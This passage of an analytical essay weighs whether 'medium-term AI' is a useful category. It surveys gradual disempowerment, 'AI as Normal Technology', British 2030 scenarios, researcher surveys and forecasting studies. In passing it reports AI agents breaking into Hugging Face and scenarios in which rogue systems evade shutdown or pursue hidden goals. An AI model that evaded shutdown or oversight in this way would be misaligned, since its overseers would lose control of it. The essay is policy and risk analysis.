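People as a whole could lose influence even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked and AI's abilities never jumped suddenly. In the milder form, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but decide less and less. In the absolute form, they can no longer secure basic necessities. The usual statistics may give little warning, since in one of the paper's simplified models wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore also measure things like AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision.

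*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) merges the accumulative view and gradual disempowerment into one type, "gradual loss of control". This blurs an important difference, because Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in blackouts and war, while relative disempowerment could occur alongside economic growth and falling crime.

Gradual disempowerment conflicts most clearly with the UCLA definition in the case of a country that still holds elections, but whose ministers rely on AI to choose their policies and to write and interpret their laws. Under the loosest UCLA wording, which requires only that people be formally in charge, this is mid-range AI and falls short of existential risk. For Kulveit and colleagues, an existential catastrophe may already be under way there. The UCLA boundary rests on the assumption that AI becomes an existential danger by escaping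 human control, so it leaves out a decline that happens while people formally remain in control. Gradual disempowerment, in turn, doesn't cover a nuclear war that people start because an AI system raised a false alarm.

Jedlička's objection applies here too, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a long decline with little organised resistance. They reply in advance that competitors will displace anyone who holds back, and that companies enriched by AI will use their money to influence politics. Resistance might fail for these reasons and still lead to years of conflict and a very different outcome. Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank. If he is right, forecasts of AI can change the period they describe. He uses "social singularity" for the upheaval that people's expectations of extremely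 advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives.

### Control as a definition and control as a forecast

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy and society over decades, under continuing human control. They distinguish four steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads. Diffusion may require new laws, habits and forms of organisation, and it is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous.

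This concept does have a middle period. Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes their subject as the medium-term future of AI. A legal review in Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes. They also decline to look far beyond the world they describe. Their forecast in effect covers the years that Parson and colleagues wanted people to study.

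The two groups agree that AI can matter a great deal without a will of its own, but they use human control differently. Parson and colleagues make it part of their definition, so AI that escapes control falls into another category and cannot prove the definition false. Narayanan and Kapoor predict and recommend it. As Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises them, people can and should stay in control, and need neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs to do it. Events could prove this claim wrong, so it is riskier and more informative than the definition.

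Narayanan and Kapoor also expect less to change while people remain in control than the UCLA group did. The UCLA group expected even the meaning of governance to shift, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor stress continuity with earlier technologies and think existing institutions will shape what happens. They are also more specific about who will exercise control, expecting a growing share of people's jobs to consist of supervising AI. The UCLA group left open how much control people would really have.

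Competition may undermine that kind of control. Kulveit and colleagues think firms that insist on close supervision will lose to firms that don't. If a supervisor costs £100,000 a year and catches one AI error a year that would have cost the firm £300,000, supervision pays. If the AI improves until it makes that error once in ten years, supervision saves the firm an average of only £30,000 a year and no longer pays, even if the error would do far more damage to other people. As AI becomes more reliable, firms could therefore give up the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor predict, unless the law makes them pay for the wider damage.

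The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence against their forecast. A defender could fairly call a single incident an ordinary security failure, but that answer would become less convincing if more followed.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and only weak evidence about the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since their forecast is largely about institutions. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because their thesis had not depended on how good one model was. The objection becomes more serious if AI learns to do the slow organisational work itself, such as redesigning a firm's procedures and training its staff.

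If firms automate most office work within a year or two while people remain legally in charge, the UCLA group could call that mid-range AI, because the effects would be large and people would still have control. It would not be normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because the change would have taken far less time than the decades they forecast.

### Five futures for the same year

Governments still have to plan for particular dates, and here the calendar has kept its use. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways that AI might have developed by 2030. The office worked with experts from government, universities and industry, and built the scenarios from six uncertainties:

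- how capable AI becomes
- how widely its development and use are distributed
- whether it stays secure and under control
- how far people adopt it
- whether it replaces workers or assists them
- how well countries cooperate

Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5. The office first used the method in 2023 for an earlier set, which it made with more than 70 experts and based on five uncertainties. Using only the two extremes of each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. The office removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

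| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Security and control | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Safeguards contain most harms | Losses mostly among junior staff doing routine work |
| Open Frontier | Much the same | Rogue systems and cyberattacks do serious damage | Large layoffs in the most exposed industries |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Systems mostly act as intended | Unemployment stays stable |
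| Transformation Economy | Much the same | Systems mostly act as intended, but serious misuse persists | Unemployment reaches recession levels |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems pursue hidden goals and control critical services | Widespread displacement |

The exercise therefore treats both a slowdown and a take-off as possible within four years. In Baum's scheme, AI of medium ability comes before AGI, and the open question is how long the interval will last. Here, something close to either could exist in the same year, so a planner can no longer tell from the date which kind of AI to prepare for. Even Slow Burn assumes systems well beyond those of June 2026.

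The scenarios also separate qualities that the older definitions combined. AI is less capable in Open Frontier than in Transformation Economy, but rogue systems evade shutdown only in Open Frontier. Transformation Economy scores 4 out of 5 for security, which includes human control, but the people supervising its AI overrule it less and less, and human influence over decisions gradually declines. This world is under control by the UCLA criterion, but it also closely fits the description of relative disempowerment.

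The office offers the scenarios for testing policies, planning for shocks and challenging assumptions, and gives no probabilities. Wage insurance, for example, would suit Slow Burn, where people who lose their jobs often find new ones at much lower pay. In Transformation Economy, only half of the people who lose their jobs find new work, so wage insurance would not help the other half, and income tax revenue would be falling just as the government needed money to support them.

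None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption, the future that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument makes most interesting. The office generally assumes that better AI leads to wider use, although it concedes that legal, cultural and organisational barriers could prevent this. A ministry that tested its plans only against these scenarios would not learn how those plans would fare if powerful AI arrived but most employers hardly used it.

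Parson and colleagues had complained that the middle range offered no record to observe and no machine powerful enough to reason about in isolation. Scenarios partly solve this problem because they need neither. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had also recommended scenarios, along with the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their forecasts over several rounds after seeing one another's answers. The British exercise makes planners consider combinations they might otherwise ignore. The office published its first set of scenarios in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later, rewriting every narrative but keeping broadly the same uncertainties.

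Parson and colleagues at UCLA also wanted to know which decisions would lead to one future rather than another. The scenarios help less with that question. Their plausibility rests on expert judgement, and they give no probabilities, so events cannot contradict them as they could a forecast. They also assume that the British government does nothing new, so that officials can test their own ideas against them. This is sensible for a policy exercise, but it removes one of the decision-makers whose behaviour the UCLA group wanted to study. In Transformation Economy, the British government never responds to mass protests against AI or to populist parties campaigning against its use.

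## Analytic category or diplomatic device

Most of these later concepts cover the same subjects as the medium term without needing a middle period. So the original category may have been less a way to understand AI than a way to get two hostile groups to stop arguing.

A category has analytic content if it lets people do something they could not do as well without it. It might sort cases consistently no matter who applies it, support predictions, supply a method of study, or direct research that would not otherwise exist. A useful category need not do all four. Middle age has no exact starting point, but doctors still use the idea because it helps them decide which diseases to look for.

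### How the category performs

Medium-term AI is a poor category for classifying cases. Writers have put job loss in three different periods, and AGI within ten years can be near-term, medium-term or long-term depending on the scale. Baum partly anticipated this in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, writing that there may be no single correct scale and that different circumstances may call for different definitions. That is reasonable advice, but it means two careful people can classify the same case differently without either making a mistake.

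The category also supports few predictions. A medium-term system in Baum's sense needs a research breakthrough and falls short of human-level intelligence, but neither fact is enough to predict whom it will harm or how. The main prediction in Baum's paper is about people, namely that both camps should find the middle period important if today's techniques and social problems last until AGI.

Social effects may be hard to forecast that far ahead, whatever category is used. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier complained that people imagine AGI arriving in today's world, published an essay called "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about its social effects, overall, did not get even the direction of change right. Kokotajlo conceded this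 in a podcast discussion with one of them. They think no one could predict AI's social effects three to five years ahead, even if its capabilities stopped improving. This is only one forecaster's record, but it is relevant because the UCLA group most wanted to study social effects.

The category is more useful as a guide to method. Parson and colleagues told researchers to study the people and organisations that make decisions about AI, and this approach helped to explain the Hugging Face break-in. But the approach does not depend on a middle period. They took it from research since the 1960s on energy, weapons and other disputed technologies, which found that a technology's effects come from how people develop and use it, so nobody can assess the technology apart from its economic and political setting.

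Whether the category produced new research is harder to judge, because nobody knows what researchers would have written without it. It clearly led to Baum's paper. When he wrote it, he knew of only two other publications, both by Parson and colleagues, that explicitly treated medium-term AI as a topic deserving its own attention.

The Edmonton meeting should be the best case, since Parson helped to organise it. The organisers gave one of the first day's four briefing sessions to "larger-scale and medium-term issues", then let the participants choose the projects. Parson and colleagues report that the participants proposed twelve projects and chose eight. The organisers had asked for important problems that did not duplicate existing work and that a group could make progress on in the time available, but they had not asked for medium-term ones.

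The middle ground could evidently attract researchers without much help from the category, since others reached it independently. Geist and Lohn did so through their work on nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor had dealt with present and near-term effects in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*. They turned to the medium-term future in 2025, after their essay on normal technology became unexpectedly influential, and renamed the newsletter.

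### The case that peace was the point

Baum himself provides the best evidence for the diplomatic reading. He gives two reasons for studying the medium term: people have neglected it relative to its importance, and it could let presentists and futurists "channel energy that may otherwise be spent on hashing out disagreements" into a shared topic. He discusses the second reason at much greater length, calls it the "consensus value" of medium-term AI, and says it will remain a major theme. His section on the period's intrinsic importance is one paragraph long and offers no way to measure it, and his section on techniques is a two-sentence placeholder. He concludes that the medium term will matter in all four areas he examined, but admits that this is "not much of a conclusion" because AI already matters and will probably matter more.

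His definition also suggests a diplomatic purpose. It measures the near term by feasibility and the long term by capability, so each camp could recognise its own terms in it. Someone who only wanted to classify AI would probably have used a single scale.

The diplomatic reading does not fit Parson and colleagues, who described two clusters of research in 2019 but did not propose a truce between them. They came closest to discussing the quarrel when they remarked that researchers on immediate risks had at first struggled to get as much attention as existential threats did. They argued for studying the medium term because it was neglected and offered a chance to influence events, and that argument would be equally strong or weak if the two camps had never quarrelled.

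Baum also says that medium-term AI can be important in its own right, whatever either camp thinks of it. He adds that people today may be able to influence the medium term, but mostly assumes this rather than arguing for it. His conclusion is modest, but that is not a strong objection to it, since a fact can be obvious and still neglected.

The medium term can be both a diplomatic device and an analytic category. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an "incompletely theorised agreement" when people accept the same decision for different reasons, and Baum's hypothesis requires roughly this kind of agreement. The agreement still needs some content, because people are unlikely to go on caring about a period in which nothing important happens. Baum's discussion of how long institutions last provides some, and is worth reading apart from the dispute between the camps.

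Vague wording can help reconcile people focused on present harms with those focused on superintelligence, because each group can read it in its own way, but analysis needs terms that both groups read alike. Baum's mixed definition suggests that he gave up some precision to reconcile the two groups. This is a reason to distrust his boundaries, but it does not discredit what he says about institutions or companies.

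### Who paid

Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records a gift of $1,536,222 in May 2017 for research and meetings on the governance of advanced AI. Parson and his colleague Richard Re planned to hire two fellows for three years. The money supported AI PULSE, which sponsored the Edmonton meeting with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation funded Baum's paper, and he declared no conflict of interest.

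Open Philanthropy's gift reveals little about whether the category is any good. The gift was part of the funder's work on potential risks from advanced AI, a futurist cause, and a suspicious reader might conclude that the funder was paying to make futurist worries respectable among lawyers. But it made the gift 21 months before the UCLA group published its definition, and did not mention a middle period or a truce in its short description. A group that simply followed its funder's interests would probably have written more about superintelligence. The source of the money is still worth knowing, because funders can influence which questions people ask without giving any instructions.

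### What one futurist thought

Baum left for later the question of whether actual presentists and futurists would agree that the medium term is important. Michael Aird (2020), a futurist, had already answered part of it in March 2020, two months before Baum's paper appeared. In a commentary on *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, he replied to Prunkl and Whittlestone's suggestion that present algorithms might have very long-lasting effects on inequality and privacy.

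Aird took "very long-lasting" to mean at least centuries and perhaps millions of years. If Prunkl and Whittlestone meant decades, or a century or two, such effects were "not really the key thing I'm concerned about", and he would not necessarily mind much if they got little attention.

The arithmetic behind this view treats the importance of a harm as its size in each year multiplied by the number of years it lasts. An injustice that lasts 50 years then counts for one twenty-thousandth as much as an equally bad one that lasts a million. But the same arithmetic could make present injustices important to a futurist. If there were a one-in-10,000 chance that the injustice would last a million years, that chance alone would add 100 expected years, twice the original 50. These figures are invented, but Aird allowed that present injustices could matter in this way. He could not see how current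 algorithms would have effects on that scale, but he admitted that he had not spent much time on the question and said he was open to changing his mind, though he did not expect to.

Aird was more receptive to the idea of intermediate capabilities. He agreed that AI could advance in many ways before it came close to AGI, and highlighted Prunkl and Whittlestone's call to consider what problems those advances might raise. This fits Baum's picture of a futurist who cares about the middle period because of what it leads to, although Aird did not explain his interest. His comments are also limited evidence for that picture, since he was only one person writing about a different paper.

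### A complaint that a new date does not answer

Baum thought presentists might find the medium term "early enough for their tastes". A nearer time frame would help with the complaint that futurists look too far ahead, but many critics are mainly concerned with power and values.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how this dispute looks in the fields of AI safety and AI ethics, which roughly correspond to Baum's futurists and presentists. Safety researchers treat alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, as a matter of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a matter of justice and ask whose wishes the AI serves. Suppose an employer's hiring software rejects most applicants from poor districts. A safety researcher might ask whether the software does what the employer intended, but an ethics researcher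 would also ask why the employer's intention should be the standard.

Critics from AI ethics and AI safety fault each other for reasons that depend little on when harms might occur. Ethics critics say that concentrating on unlikely catastrophes leads to "deferred justice", in which fairness waits until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. Safety critics answer that calls for justice are often too general for engineers to act on.

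In *The real long-term dangers of AI*, Bailey and Schneider report a harsher charge, that people concerned with the far future have worked with big technology companies to distract regulators from bias and privacy. If that were true, moving the debate to the medium term would not help. A company that wants regulators to ignore its current products gains about as much when they focus on 2035 as when they focus on 2075.

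Presentists who care about power could still take an interest in the medium term, since Parson and colleagues expected extreme concentrations of wealth and power in that period. But their interest would be in power, which they can also study in the present.

The two camps may differ less in their values than these complaints suggest. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that someone who prioritizes helping the worst-off would probably work on fairness, regardless of that person's beliefs about uncertain or extreme risks. Aird replied that the same value could lead someone to work on preventing extinction. That person might count future people equally, consider death worse than the harms that social justice work can relieve, and expect some of the work on extinction to prevent a lasting tyranny in which many people would suffer terribly.

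*Why They Disagree* (2025) finds that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and predictions, and only secondarily about morals. It uses an automated method to map the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It covers existential risk, jobs and human relationships but not discrimination, the subject presentists most often make moral complaints about, so the finding may not extend to that part of the dispute.

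### What AI researchers worry about

If the disagreement is mostly about predictions, surveys of opinion might show where the two sides overlap. The largest is Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. All had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Of these, 1,345 said how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five had the largest share of people answering "substantial" or "extreme":

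| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI manipulates large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens inequality by benefiting certain people disproportionately | 71% |

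Four of the five closely match effects that Parson and colleagues placed in the middle range: convincing fakes, political manipulation, durable totalitarianism and concentrated wealth. Grace and colleagues also rank all eleven scenarios from most to least extreme concern, with discrimination by AI sixth and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals seventh. Researchers therefore seem to have worried less about either camp's best-known fear than about several dangers in between.

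The figures also suggest that many researchers belong to more than one camp. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 per cent were seriously concerned about both false information and dangerous groups, because the two shares, 86 and 73 per cent, add up to 159 per cent.

This result does not show that the researchers singled out the medium term, however, because the thirty years from 2023 could include all three periods. Grace and colleagues combined the researchers' forecasts and found an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A respondent worried about false information might have been thinking of the next election or of the 2040s. Grace and colleagues also point out that the survey cannot show whether respondents thought a scenario was especially likely or especially harmful. False information may have ranked first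 because it was already a problem.

Other questions in the survey bear more directly on the original quarrel. The survey summarised Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those asked, 54 per cent thought this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Many seem to have shared the futurists' view of what matters but also the presentists' doubt about what anyone can usefully do today.

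The survey also asked how much priority society should give to AI safety research, and gave examples of such research. As a small experiment, half of the people asked in 2023 saw an extra example about bias in AI. The extra example made no difference to the answers, and 70 per cent overall wanted more priority for safety research. At least among these researchers, support for safety work did not depend on whether its description mentioned a present harm.

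A survey about the medium term would need careful wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task, the date by which respondents gave an even chance moved from 2047 to 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so answers about a period that ends with AGI would probably depend just as much on the wording.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a much smaller study in which people could argue with one another. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters",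 people with strong records of accurate prediction. The concerned participants were specialists suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4's release, rather than to the other side's arguments. Open Philanthropy funded this study too, so any hope it had for agreement did not determine the result.

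The participants also looked for events that would change their minds by 2030, when a medium term of five to ten years from 2020 would end. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a useful question, someone puts the risk at 25 per cent and sees a one-in-five chance of an event that would lower that estimate to 6.2 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. The average, weighted by probability, is still 25 per cent, but the person learns something either way.

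One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent. Near-term economic effects did not seem to be an important source of disagreement. So even if both sides agreed about what had happened in the middle years, most of their disagreement about the end of the century would probably remain.

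The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. The Hugging Face break-in was a demonstration of a kind, although breaking into a company's computers is not the same as self-replication or avoiding shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile.

The groups agreed more about what AI might eventually do. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of thought. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

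Together, the sceptics' answers imply about 350 years in which extremely capable AI exists and people still mostly decide what happens, while the concerned group expected hardly any such period. The sceptics' 350 years could be a middle range by the UCLA definition, but by Baum's the long term would have begun, or nearly begun, by 2100. Much of the disagreement between the groups was therefore about how long the middle would last, and a shared interest in the middle would not resolve that.

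The study provides little evidence about presentists, because it chose participants by how likely they thought a catastrophe was, not by whether they worried about discrimination or corporate power. It is also too early to say whose forecasts of the distant future deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked predictions that 169 people made in 2022. On 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics whose answers were known by mid-2025, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

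### Who writes papers with whom

Safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with people in their own camp, which suggests that the camps are not merging. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 about safety or ethics. They scored each paper by how many of its keywords belonged to each field, and each author by their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. If they had chosen co-authors at random, the figure would have been roughly half.

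The divide is probably less stark than this suggests. Writing a safety paper together makes both co-authors count as safety researchers, so the method itself produces some of the match between co-authors' fields. By Roytburg and Miller's classification, 51 per cent of these authors had worked on a mixture of the two subjects, 27 per cent on safety alone and 22 per cent on ethics alone. The published percentages seem to fit together only if the calculation assigned each mixed author to one side, which hides many people who work in both fields.

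Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network. The distances between authors are better evidence of a gap. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs from opposite fields were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected by chance.

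The study suggests that the two fields were still largely separate in 2025. It sorts papers by subject rather than period, so it cannot show whether medium-term topics brought people together. Because it begins in 2020, it also cannot show how the gap has changed since Baum and others first proposed reconciliation. It leaves out journals and law-school series, where Baum and Parson published.

Roytburg and Miller propose joint conferences, combined methods and shared tests. One such test would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. These remedies resemble Baum's earlier proposal that the camps do work that serves both, and they do not require anyone to care about a middle period.

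### Agreement about the next few years

The closest thing to the agreement Baum hoped for came in November 2025. In April of that year, Narayanan and Kapoor had published *AI as Normal Technology*, and Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In July, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which they agreed.

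Five points are about what to expect. For example, they agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that it would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning AI that could do almost everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. The other six, mostly about policy, include agreement that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, that governments should build up their own expertise, and that secret, rapid improvement in AI's capabilities would be dangerous.

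Narayanan and Kapoor still disagreed widely with three *AI 2027* authors about the long term. The three gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The eleven-point statement is good evidence that people with very different long-term expectations can agree about the nearer future, but it only partly supports Baum's hypothesis. None of its points is about discrimination or privacy, and both groups were writing about the future of AI, so it does not show what Crawford and other presentists would accept. The two groups could also agree fairly easily about the next few years, because both expect much the same developments until AI comes close to strong AGI. One group thought these might be the last years before everything changed, while the other expected gradual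 adoption to continue long afterwards.

Some of the forecasts they shared were also wrong. Kapoor and colleagues agreed that AI would probably be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by late 2026 AI models were solving major open problems in mathematics. They also expected that AI would be unable to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI, yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked on their own for days. When both sides agree about the middle period, they may be making the same mistake.

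The dispute about timing also continues. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, rejects several of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including what it describes as their view that people should not prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. Etzioni and his critics argued about nearly the same thing in 2016.

Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against looking for a middle position between the two theories. They argued that each is a connected set of ideas about how technology changes society, and that combining pieces of both may produce an inconsistent "hodgepodge". They found that even a question about dates could favour one side. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035 or 2045, but they did not think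 such detailed scenarios were meaningful. They cared more about finding policies that both sides could support, and expected even the easy ones to be hard to put into practice.
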